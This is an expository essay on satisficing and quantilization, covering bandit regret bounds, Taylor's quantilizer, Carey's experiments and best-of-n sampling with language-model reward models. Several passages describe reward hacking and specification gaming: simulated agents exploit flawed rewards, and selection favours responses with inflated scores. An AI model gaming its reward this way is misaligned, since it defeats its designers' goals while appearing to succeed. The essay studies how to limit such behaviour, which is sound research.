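Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less favourable to satisficing. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) describes records of online book purchases from a panel of 152,000 internet users. A satisficer should buy from the last shop visited, unless they have visited every shop, and should be more likely to stop after seeing a low price. Some buyers went back to an earlier shop, and the price buyers had just seen didn't affect whether they kept searching. A model in which buyers decide in advance how many shops to visit fits this behaviour better. However, the analysis had to use other recent purchases to infer the prices at shops where the person didn't buy, and Dean warns that the data have little power to separate the theories.

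### Manski's model of when to satisfice

These experiments test when people stop searching, but not whether they should have satisficed at all. Manski (2017), in *Optimize, satisfice, or choose without deliberation*, offers a theory of both. The agent knows that every payoff lies between $L$ and $U$ but has no probability distribution over the payoffs. It can take an arbitrary option with no deduction from its payoff, find the best option for a deduction of $K$, or satisfice. To satisfice, it names an aspiration level and learns whether any option reaches it, for a deduction of $k$. It can repeat this as many times as it likes, with the same deduction each time.

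The agent wants to minimize its maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the best payoff available and what the agent ends up with after costs. Each answer tells it whether the best payoff is above or below the level it named. In the worst case, the best payoff is in the wider of the two ranges, so the agent should name the midpoint. After $M$ rounds, its maximum regret is

$$R(M) = kM + \frac{U-L}{2^M}$$

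Round $M$ costs $k$ and narrows the range by $(U-L)/2^M$. It is therefore worthwhile as long as $2^M \leq (U-L)/k$, which gives

$$M^* = \left\lfloor \log_2\frac{U-L}{k} \right\rfloor$$

With payoffs between 1 and 100 and a cost of 5 a round, the agent plans four rounds and has a maximum regret of about 26.2. The agent should find the best option if doing so costs less than 26.2, and satisfice if it costs more.

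This agent is a satisficer with a moving aspiration level, much as Simon described, but it uses the levels to search for the best option. When each round of questioning reduces its net payoff only slightly, the agent is very close to a maximizer. For example, if the reduction is 0.1 per round, it plans nine rounds and ends up within 0.2 of the best payoff.

Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, tested the theory on 48 people, each of whom faced 100 problems with payoffs between 1 and 100. Their choice among the three strategies matched the theory in 56.1% of the 4,800 decisions. This is weak support, since satisficing every time would have matched it in 65%. Participants took an option without deliberating half the time, although the theory recommends this in only 17.5% of cases, and they usually satisficed for fewer rounds than it prescribes.

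The theory predicted aspiration levels better. On average, people put a weight of 0.44 on the lower bound and 0.55 on the upper one, close to the midpoint, which puts 0.5 on each. But the midpoint is also an obvious guess for someone who has never thought about regret. Participants earned more on average than they would have with the theory's strategy (31.8 units against 24.3) but had more regret, so they may have had a different goal. *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* (2019) reanalyses the same aspiration levels, assuming that people were maximizing expected utility and believed every payoff was equally likely.

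### Telling a fixed threshold from costly search

An observer can't always identify a satisficer, even from a complete record of its search, because an optimal searcher also stops at the first option above some level. To tell the two apart, the observer has to change how much each look subtracts from the searcher's payoff. When that amount is small enough, an optimal searcher keeps looking until it finds E, while an agent with a fixed threshold of 10 still accepts the standard order.

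The students working out sums didn't have fixed thresholds in this sense, because their levels fell when the sums got harder.

An observer who sees only searches that use many resources could therefore mistake an optimal searcher for an agent that is content with 10 parts. Moderate choices are evidence of a fixed threshold only if the agent keeps making them when searching further takes almost no resources and a much better option exists.

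## Absolute, relative and quantile thresholds when options are learned by trial

An agent often can't tell what an option is worth from a single trial. A supplier that delivers nothing on the first order may be reliable afterwards, so the agent has to order repeatedly to estimate how much it delivers on average. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit. The agent faces $K$ options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random reward from it. It has to divide its rounds between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the arm that has done best so far.

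Maximizing algorithms aim for low regret, the total reward an agent gives up by not picking the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the highest average reward and $a_t$ is the arm picked in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - E[\mu_{a_t}]\right)$$

For a satisficer, regret should count only the shortfall from its threshold, so the measure depends on how the threshold is set.

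### Three kinds of threshold

The threshold can be a fixed value $S$, a distance $\varepsilon$ below the best average, or a place in the ranking, such as the top $k$ options. Options within $\varepsilon$ of the best average are called ε-optimal. In the table, $\mu_i$ is the average reward of option $i$, and $\mu_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest average.

| Threshold | Regret added by picking option $i$ | Setting in the parts problem | Acceptable options |
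|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | $\max(S-\mu_i,\,0)$ | 10 parts | A, C, D, E |
| Distance from the best | $\max(\mu^*-\varepsilon-\mu_i,\,0)$ | within 5% of the best | E |
| Place in the ranking | $\max(\mu_{(k)}-\mu_i,\,0)$ | top two of five | D, E |

The best mean is 499.5, so an option within 5% of it must average at least 474.5 parts. A standard order adds 463.1 to the regret under the relative threshold, 8.6 under the ranking, and nothing under the fixed value.

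A place in the ranking is a quantile of the options. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) instead ranks arms by a quantile of each arm's own rewards, such as the median, as quantile maximizers do.

### When the menu changes

A relative threshold changes with the best option. If E is removed, the best mean drops to 20 and only D is within 5% of it. If D is removed too, the best mean is 11.76, and both A and C are acceptable. Adding an option with a mean of 10,000 parts would make even E unacceptable. The job needs only 10 parts in all these cases, and a fixed threshold of 10 always accepts A.

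A wider margin doesn't solve this. With all five options available, an $\varepsilon$ of 489.5 parts accepts the same options as a fixed threshold of 10. But once E is gone, the same margin accepts every remaining option, including B.

A quantile threshold depends on how we count options, even when nothing about the suppliers changes. Suppose the agent accepts the top 40%, which is two options out of five. If we list the standard order separately for each of ten suppliers, there are 14 options, and the top 40% contains five of them: E, D, C and two standard orders. If we instead list two ways of commandeering every supplier, the agent accepts only those two and no longer accepts D.

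Weighting options by a probability distribution is one way to avoid this. In *Max-Quantile Grouped Infinite-Arm Bandits* (2022), the agent draws new arms from a "reservoir" distribution, and an arm's quantile is its place in that distribution. With the base probabilities as the reservoir, E, D and C together make up only 11.1%, so the top 40% extends into A. Splitting A into ten orders no longer matters as long as their probabilities add up to 0.6. Quantilizers, which draw at random from a top fraction, also measure that fraction by probability.

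### Eight satisficing objectives

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, describe eight satisficing objectives, which combine three two-way choices: whether the average reward or each individual reward has to reach the threshold, whether the agent has to optimize or only be satisfied, and whether it must be certain that it has succeeded or can stop at a confidence of $1-\delta$.

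| What has to reach the threshold | Options that reach it | Certainty required | Confidence of $1-\delta$ suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Only the best | Standard bandit | δ-sufficing |
| Average reward | Two or more | Satisfaction in mean reward | (M, δ)-satisficing |
| Each reward, with high enough probability | Only the best | Robust bandit | δ-robust sufficing |
| Each reward, with high enough probability | Two or more | Robust satisfaction | (Π, δ)-robust satisficing |

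$M$ is the threshold on the average and $\Pi$ is the threshold on the probability. Optimizing and being satisfied differ only in where the threshold lies, as the second column shows. In the parts problem, requiring a 0.95 chance of at least 10 parts gives robust satisfaction. Raising the required chance to 0.99 gives a robust bandit, because only E qualifies.

When rewards follow a normal distribution, the robust objectives reduce to the others. The chance that an arm with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$ yields at least $d$ is $\Phi((m-d)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The agent can therefore treat $(m-d)/s$, which is Roy's safety-first ratio again, as the arm's average reward. This relies on the shape of the distribution. The long shot's ratio of 0.05 would give it a 52% chance of success if its deliveries were normally distributed, but its true chance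 is 1%.

The confidence level changes what counts as regret, because Reverdy and colleagues count a bad arm only when the agent is not yet confident that the arm is acceptable. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the agent wrongly believes with 96% confidence that B averages 10 parts, ordering B adds no regret. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that the finite regret of these objectives depends on this changed definition.

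### Why regret can stop growing

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a maximizer's regret has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A poor record may be bad luck, so the agent can never be certain that a neglected arm isn't the best one. Wrongly dismissing the best arm loses reward in every later round, so over $T$ rounds the agent must keep the chance of this mistake to about $1/T$. Each trial of an arm reduces that chance by a roughly constant factor, so reaching $1/T$ takes a number of trials proportional to $\log T$.

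A satisficer with an attainable fixed threshold $S$ doesn't have this problem. Once it has an arm whose true mean is above $S$, it doesn't matter whether another arm is better. If its current arm's true mean is below $S$, it will learn this by continuing to try that arm.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, prove that a very simple algorithm is enough. It tries each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest observed average if that average is at least $S$, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance of a bad arm below $S$, and $\Delta_*$ the distance of the best arm above it. Then for any number of rounds

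$$R_T^S \;\leq\; \sum_{i:\,\mu_i<S}\left(\Delta_i+\frac{2}{\Delta_i}+\frac{2\Delta_i}{\Delta_*^2}\right)$$

The term $\Delta_i$ comes from the initial trial. The next term covers rounds in which a bad arm looks acceptable. After $n$ trials, the chance that its observed average is still at least $S$ is at most $e^{-n\Delta_i^2/2}$. Summing over $n$ gives at most $2/\Delta_i^2$ such rounds on average, each adding $\Delta_i$ to the regret. The last term covers rounds in which every arm looks bad. By the same calculation, the agent tries the best arm at most $2/\Delta_*^2$ times while it looks bad. Since the agent picks at random in those rounds, it tries each bad arm as often as the best one on average.

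Suppose two arms average 0.5 and 0.7, their rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and $S$ is 0.6. The satisficer's expected regret never exceeds 40.1. In the long run, a standard maximizing algorithm has to try the worse arm about $50\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, so its expected regret against the same threshold is about 69 after a million rounds and 104 after a billion.

Reverdy and colleagues had claimed that regret must grow logarithmically here too if the agent requires certainty. They used a theorem about agents that pick $k$ arms at once and so have to identify the $k$ best. Michel and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because a satisficer needs only one acceptable arm.

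### Conditions for bounded regret

At least one arm must average more than $S$, extreme rewards must be rare enough, and the averages must not change. Michel and colleagues note that a different algorithm also covers the case where the best arm averages exactly $S$. If no arm reaches $S$, every round adds to the satisficing regret, which grows in proportion to $T$. Michel and colleagues propose Sat-UCB for agents that don't know whether $S$ is attainable. It plays any arm whose observed average is at least $S$. If there is none, it picks at random among arms that could still plausibly reach $S$. If no arm could, it switches to a standard maximizing algorithm. Sat-UCB's satisficing regret is bounded when $S$ is attainable, and its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically when $S$ isn't.

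Bounded regret can still be large. A bad arm is harder to tell from an acceptable one when it lies closer to the threshold, and Michel and colleagues show that a term proportional to $1/\Delta_i$ is unavoidable in the worst case. This makes the bound useless for a continuous range of options, such as all possible prices, because some of them lie just below $S$. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) handles such cases in rounds. In each round, the agent uses a standard algorithm to pick a candidate, tries it many times, then keeps it until a cautious estimate of its average drops below $S$. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies a similar procedure to agents with limited resources.

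Even one change in the averages can break the guarantee. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, divide time into $L$ periods with constant averages. If the agent knew when each period began, it could restart each time, and its regret would be at most proportional to $L$. If it doesn't know, the best achievable regret is proportional to $L\log T$ whenever there are at least two periods. This is roughly because an agent that reacts quickly to bad results also reacts to bad luck, which it will meet more often over more rounds. Regret stays bounded if one arm is always acceptable and no acceptable arm ever becomes unacceptable.

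### Learning with a relative threshold or a ranking

An agent with a relative threshold doesn't know $\mu^*$, so it doesn't know its own threshold. However good its current arm is, another might be more than $\varepsilon$ better. Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor studied this version of regret, which they call lenient regret. According to Michel and colleagues, Merlis and Mannor's bounds are logarithmic in general and constant when rewards can't exceed 1 and $\mu^*$ is above $1-\varepsilon$. In that case, any arm that averages at least $1-\varepsilon$ is ε-optimal, so $1-\varepsilon$ works as an attainable fixed threshold.

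The agent can instead stop once it has found an ε-optimal arm with probability $1-\delta$. The number of trials this takes is finite and grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, so halving ε quadruples it.

When the threshold is a rank, such as the top 10%, the agent doesn't need to try every arm. If it draws 29 arms at random, it has a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 10%, whether there are a hundred arms or a million. It still has to work out which of the 29 is best.

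### Satisficing to save time

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) uses ε-optimality because finding the best option may take too long. In its simplest example, there is a huge number of actions, each with a fixed reward that is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and revealed exactly by a single trial. Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, draws a plausible guess about all the rewards and plays the action that is best under that guess. With so many actions, some untried action almost always has a higher guessed reward than any already tried, so the algorithm keeps trying new ones.

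Their alternative is to settle for the first action worth at least $1-\varepsilon$. The agent discounts the future, so a reward $t$ rounds away counts for $\alpha^t$ of its value. Before it settles, it tries fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ unsatisfactory actions on average, for a total regret of at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$. After that it falls short of the best by $\varepsilon/2$ per round on average, which adds at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, the two parts are equal and

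$$\text{discounted regret} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

Thompson sampling has a discounted regret of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, this is 50, compared with at most 10 for the satisficer. If $\alpha$ is 0.9999, this is 5,000, compared with at most 100.

Russo and Van Roy explain the advantage by how much less the agent has to learn. Identifying the best of a million actions takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first action within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, however many actions there are. In general, they look for the target action that requires the least information about the unknown rewards while falling short of the best by at most $D$ on average. Engineers face the same trade-off when they compress a signal and accept some distortion. The agent in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) computes such a target itself rather than getting one from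 its designer.

This agent is still trying to maximize. Russo and Van Roy define satisficing regret as the discounted sum of $R^*-D-R_t$, where $R^*$ is the best average reward and $R_t$ is the reward received. Unlike in the regrets in the table, the terms can be negative, so rewards above the threshold make up for earlier shortfalls. Satisficing regret equals ordinary regret minus the constant $D/(1-\alpha)$, so the policy that minimizes one also minimizes the other. The agent accepts a good enough action only because it discounts future rewards. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ approaches 0, and the agent requires an action closer and closer to the best.

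### Risk-sensitive satisficing

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analyse a rule that combines the threshold with the number of trials. If the agent has tried option $i$ $n_i$ times with an observed average of $E_i$, and $R$ is its aspiration level, the option's value is

$$RS_i = n_i\,(E_i-R)$$

The agent always picks the option with the highest value. In *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021) divide this value by the total number of trials, which doesn't change the ranking, and extend the rule to options described by several features.

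In Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's example, one option has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. If $R$ is 0.7, both fall short, with values of −2.1 and −0.2, and the agent picks the option it has tried less. If $R$ is 0.3, both are satisfactory, with values of 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent picks the option it has tried more, even though its average is lower. The agent therefore takes risks when it is below its aspiration level and avoids them when it is above. Some foraging animals behave similarly, preferring variable food sources when their expected intake is too low.

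Each trial adds the reward minus $R$ to the chosen option's value. If the option's true mean reward is below $R$, its value therefore falls as the agent keeps picking it, until another option has a higher value. If the mean is above $R$, the value rises. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some option's mean exceeds $R$, the agent eventually picks only such options.

Suppose $R$ is 10 in the parts problem, untried options have a value of 0, and the agent starts with the standard order. A delivery adds 2 to that option's value and a failure subtracts 10, for an average gain of 1.4. The agent has a 70% chance of never trying another option. If it starts with E, it will almost certainly stay with E.

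### A threshold that turns a satisficer into an optimizer

If $R$ lies between the best average and the second best, only the best option is acceptable, so the agent has to find it. With $R$ halfway between them, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derive a finite limit on ordinary regret. For two options that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the limit is about 50. They acknowledge that their derivation uses approximations, but regret stayed below the limit in their simulations. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had already proved in 2013 that an agent with a reference value between the best option and the rest can keep its regret bounded.

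This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, whose agent starts with no information about the averages. Here the threshold gives the agent information, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a type of "cheating". In the parts problem, any level between 20 and 499.5 has this effect. An agent with $R$ at 260 gives up on the standard order after one delivery and eventually settles on E.

Thresholds can also be used to search directly for the best average. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest giving several agents different thresholds. If one agent meets its threshold and the agent with the next higher threshold fails, the best average lies between those two thresholds.

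### Thresholds set too high

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, show that the same rule can be written as a weighted average. If $\rho_i$ is option $i$'s share of all trials so far, the agent behaves as if it estimated the option's reward to be

$$q_i = (1-\rho_i)\,R+\rho_i\,E_i$$

The aspiration level $R$ works like an initial belief about every option. Suppose $R$ is 0.6 and an option that averages 0.2 accounts for half the trials, so the agent estimates its value at 0.4. If the agent then stops choosing it until its share falls to 5%, the estimate rises to 0.58, although the agent still remembers all the bad results.

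An unattainable threshold keeps drawing the agent back to options it has abandoned. Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options that each gave a reward of 1 or 0, and set the threshold at 1.0, the highest possible reward. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds because the agent never stopped exploring.

Under this formula, the options' values stay close together in the long run, because the agent always picks the option with the highest value and each option loses value when picked. Each option's share of the trials is therefore proportional to $1/(R-\mu_i)$. If the agent in the parts problem requires 600 parts, it commandeers every supplier (option E) in about 59% of rounds and picks each of the other options in about 10%. If it requires 6,000, E's share falls to 21%. The higher level makes this agent less extreme only because all five options fall almost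 equally short of it.

Shinriki and colleagues also tested a version that lowers an unattainable level as evidence comes in. The adjusted level stays above the best observed average, by a margin that shrinks as the agent becomes surer that the other options are worse. The adjustment reduced regret, and the agent did better than a variant of Sat-UCB when the initial level was 1.0. But it turns a fixed threshold into one that follows the best option. In the parts problem, it would lower a level of 600 towards E's average of 499.5, and the agent would end up commandeering every supplier almost every time.

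## Choosing at random among acceptable options

When several options meet the threshold, the agent can pick one at random instead of taking the first it finds. In the parts problem with a threshold of 10 on the mean, A, C, D and E are acceptable. An agent that gives each the same chance picks E, which commandeers every supplier, a quarter of the time. A person in its place would pick E once in a thousand times, so the agent is 250 times as likely to do it.

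Like a quantile threshold, the draw depends on how someone lists the options. If the list has ten ways of commandeering the suppliers instead of one, the chance that the agent commandeers them rises to 10 in 13.

### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a base distribution over what people would ordinarily do. It ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents the quantilizer as a formalization of satisficing.

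Suppose $q$ is 0.1. E has the highest mean and uses up 0.001 of the 0.1. D uses another 0.01, and the remaining 0.089 comes from C, whose base probability is 0.10. Dividing by 0.1 gives E a probability of 0.01, D 0.10 and C 0.89.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Mean number of parts | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.60 | 0.289 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 11.3 | 2.9 |
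| Uniform draw, threshold 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 135.7 | 25.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 68.0 | 13.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 499.5 | 90 |

With $q$ at 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and with $q$ at 0.001 it is the plain maximizer.

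The 0.1-quantilizer gets at least 10 parts only 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard order, because it takes the long shot one time in ten. It does this because its utility function counts parts the agent doesn't need. If the agent instead ranks options by their chance of delivering at least 10 parts, it picks C with probability 0.99 and E with probability 0.01, and it succeeds 98% of the time. A maximizer with the same step utility always picks E.

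### The cap on hidden costs

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the base probability of option $a$ and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An option entirely inside the top fraction $q$ has probability $\gamma(a)/q$ of being picked, an option on the boundary has less, and every other option has probability 0. So $Q(a) \leq \gamma(a)/q$ for every option.

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that the utility function leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

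$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much hidden damage, on average, as the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or that it exists. In the parts problem, the side-effect score averages 2.9 under the base distribution, so the bound at $q = 0.1$ is 29. The actual average is 5.0. The average reaches the bound only when all the damage comes from options whose probability rises by the full factor of ten.

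The cap is also relevant to Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI pointed out that building a maximizer is often a good way to reach a threshold but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person would build a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would build one at most one time in 100,000.

All of this is relative to the base distribution. If people in this job commandeered every supplier 5% of the time, the 0.1-quantilizer would do it half the time. If a learned base distribution overestimates E's probability tenfold, the quantilizer picks E ten times as often. The uniform draw is also a quantilizer, with a uniform base distribution and a $q$ of 0.8. It raises E's probability by a factor of only 1.25, but that probability was already one in five.

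### The best strategy under the cap

Taylor proved that no other strategy can offer the same protection and get more parts. Suppose a strategy $S$ gives some option $a$ a probability greater than $\gamma(a)/q$. Let the hidden cost be $1/\gamma(a)$ for that option and zero for all others. The base distribution then has an average cost of 1, while $S$ has an average cost of $S(a)/\gamma(a)$, which is more than $1/q$. So a strategy limits every possible hidden cost to $1/q$ times the base level only if it obeys the cap on every option. If a strategy ever picks an option with a base probability of zero, its average hidden cost has no limit.

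Among strategies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. It fills the best option up to its cap, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other permitted strategy leaves room under the cap of a better option while giving some probability to a worse one, and it could gain by shifting probability from the second to the first. (Ties in utility are the only exception.)

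So the quantilizer is a kind of maximizer, constrained in the probabilities it can give to options. It does not maximize a transformed objective, since with $q$ at 0.5 it usually chooses A even though C is available. The constraint limits how strongly the agent can favour extreme options. None of the utility functions considered so far could impose this limit by being flat above the target.

### Drawing until an option passes

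An agent can also draw options from the base distribution one at a time and take the first that meets its threshold. This agent is both a quantilizer and Simon's chooser with a search order that follows ordinary human behaviour.

Let $s$ be the total base probability of the acceptable options. An acceptable draw is option $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)/s$. If the threshold applies to the same expected utility that the quantilizer ranks by, the acceptable options are exactly the top fraction $s$, so the agent quantilizes with $q = s$. With a threshold of 10 parts, $s$ is 0.711. The agent takes A with probability 0.844, C with probability 0.141, D with probability 0.014, and E with probability about 0.0014. It needs 1.4 draws on average.

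If the designer fixes $q$, the pressure is capped, but the expected utility depends on the menu. Fixing the threshold instead guarantees the expected utility but does not limit the pressure. At a threshold of 400, for example, only E is acceptable, so $s$ is 0.001 and the agent keeps drawing until E comes up.

Limiting the number of draws restores the cap. The agent can choose an option only if it draws it, and the probability of drawing option $a$ at least once in $n$ draws is at most $n\gamma(a)$. With a limit of three draws, the agent picks E with a probability of at most 0.003, whatever its threshold. Unlike a limit on how many options the agent examines in a fixed order, this limit doesn't depend on E coming late in the order.

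### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires that costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this condition. The agent's real performance is $U + I$, where $U$ is the reward it can see and $I$ is everything its designer forgot to include. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution $D$, and Carey assumes that they don't do too badly on $I$ on average, meaning $E_D[I] \geq -k$.

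If $I$ is never positive, the forgotten part is a pure cost, and the earlier proof gives

$$E_Q[U+I] \;\geq\; E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

This guarantee is quite pessimistic. Suppose each point of side effects cancels out one part, so $k$ is 2.9. Imitation then guarantees 11.3 − 2.9 = 8.4, while the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 17.5 − 29.2 = −11.7, although it actually gets 12.5. A designer who relied only on the guarantee would choose imitation.

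Hidden benefits cause more trouble, because they can offset hidden harm in the base distribution's average. Suppose the small order, B, has a hidden benefit worth 100 parts, perhaps because it keeps a local workshop open, and every other option does hidden harm worth 30. The base distribution's average hidden value is then +7.6, but the 0.1-quantilizer never picks B, so the hidden value of its choice is always −30. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can't exceed $c$, the guarantee drops by a further $(1-q)c/q$, which is $9c$ at $q = 0.1$.

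The quantilizer loses its advantage when hidden benefits have no upper limit. If hidden harm is still limited to $c$, maximizing $U$ guarantees the maximum minus $c$, imitation guarantees its usual average minus $k$, and no mixture can guarantee more than the better of the two. If hidden harm is also unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, because any departure from the base distribution makes one option more likely and another less likely, and in the worst case the first carries enormous harm and the second a compensating benefit.

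I find it hard to say which case is typical.

A narrow task with few side benefits is close to the pure-cost case, but decisions with long chains of consequences can have large hidden costs and benefits.

### Three early experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a reward that the agent can exploit. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as fast as possible, but the reward is how far right the car is. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the reward is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the reward is the game score, but the designer doesn't want the agent to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

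The three tasks had 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations. The imitator learned from all of them, and the quantilizers learned from the fraction with the highest visible reward. A reinforcement learner trained directly on that reward exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

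The quantilizers did better than this learner every time, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation, but those with larger $q$ hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theoretical guarantee applied.

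Carey notes that a learned quantilizer has errors that the theory leaves out, because it is trained on only a sample of the base distribution and imitates it imperfectly. A smaller $q$ also leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from. The top 1% is about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations but only about four of 380, which is little data for learning to play pinball.

### Best-of-n sampling

Language models have since made base distributions easy to obtain, because a model trained on human text can produce as many samples as needed. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

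Best-of-$n$ can only pick a response that appears among its $n$ draws, so it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. The same cap applies to a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ and to any other rule that picks one of $n$ samples. In the parts problem, best-of-10 picks A with probability 0.31, C with 0.59, D with 0.09 and E with 0.01. It gets 17.3 parts on average, just below the 0.1-quantilizer's 17.5.

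But increasing $n$ both makes a good response more likely to appear and loosens the cap. With 1,000 samples, the agent picks E 63% of the time. To use more samples without adding optimization pressure, it could draw 1,000 and pick at random from the best 100. The probability of picking any given option is then at most ten times its base probability, and this limit holds for any number of samples as long as the agent picks from the best tenth.

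*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how a small language model's accuracy changes as this pressure grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was reasonably accurate on typical responses, but the more samples it scored, the more likely the highest-scoring response was to be an unusual one with an inflated score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

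### How the damage grows with n

The hidden-cost proof explains much of this decline. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the base model. Squared error counts as a hidden cost because it is never negative. Best-of-n can therefore raise its average to at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so the root-mean-square error on the selected response is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

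Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combined this with the benefit of a larger sample. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. $C$ measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its responses than the base model does. If $C$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two terms are equal at $n = 100$, where each is 0.1. At 10,000 samples the first term has almost vanished, but the second has reached 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also proved that the second term isn't just a loose bound, because for some problems the shortfall really does grow at that rate.

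Their alternative gives a response with score $\hat r$ a probability of

$$\gamma(a)\cdot\max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(a)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting chosen in advance and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, this rule drops everything below a cutoff and limits the factor for the rest. Unlike a quantilizer, it gives more weight to higher scores above the cutoff. More samples only make the approximation better, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. In experiments on GSM8K, best-of-n rose and then fell, while this rule levelled off.

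In the parts problem, a $\beta$ of about 54 raises E's probability tenfold, to 0.01, as the 0.1-quantilizer does. The mean is then 15.8 parts, compared with the quantilizer's 17.5, because the rule leaves the probabilities of the ordinary options almost unchanged. Taylor's theorem implies that the rule can't do better than the quantilizer under the same cap. Huang and colleagues assume instead that the average squared error is known, and their rule then has the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor.

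### Finding the turning point

Even with a cap, the designer has to find out how much pressure is useful. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as $n$ increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so the designer has at most one peak to look for.

Take a simple case. A response at position $u$ in the reward model's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, is truly worth $u$, except that the top 5% are worthless. The average true reward of best-of-n is

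$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.95)^{n+1}$$

which is 0.45 for a single sample, 0.62 for four and 0.07 for fifty. A quantilizer does best with a $q$ of about 0.31, when it averages 0.69. With a $q$ of 0.05 or less, it draws only worthless responses. Quantilizing spreads the probability evenly over the top fraction, so it puts less on the very top than best-of-n does, but a small enough $q$ is just as bad.

Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by comparing the reward model with true scores on a calibration sample. In one test, they tuned soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the score. The reward model disagreed with the true scores only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned rule had a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. When a reward model disagreed with the true reward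 throughout, the best setting was to ignore the reward model and sample from the base model. Unlike the original quantilizer, the method needs some true scores.

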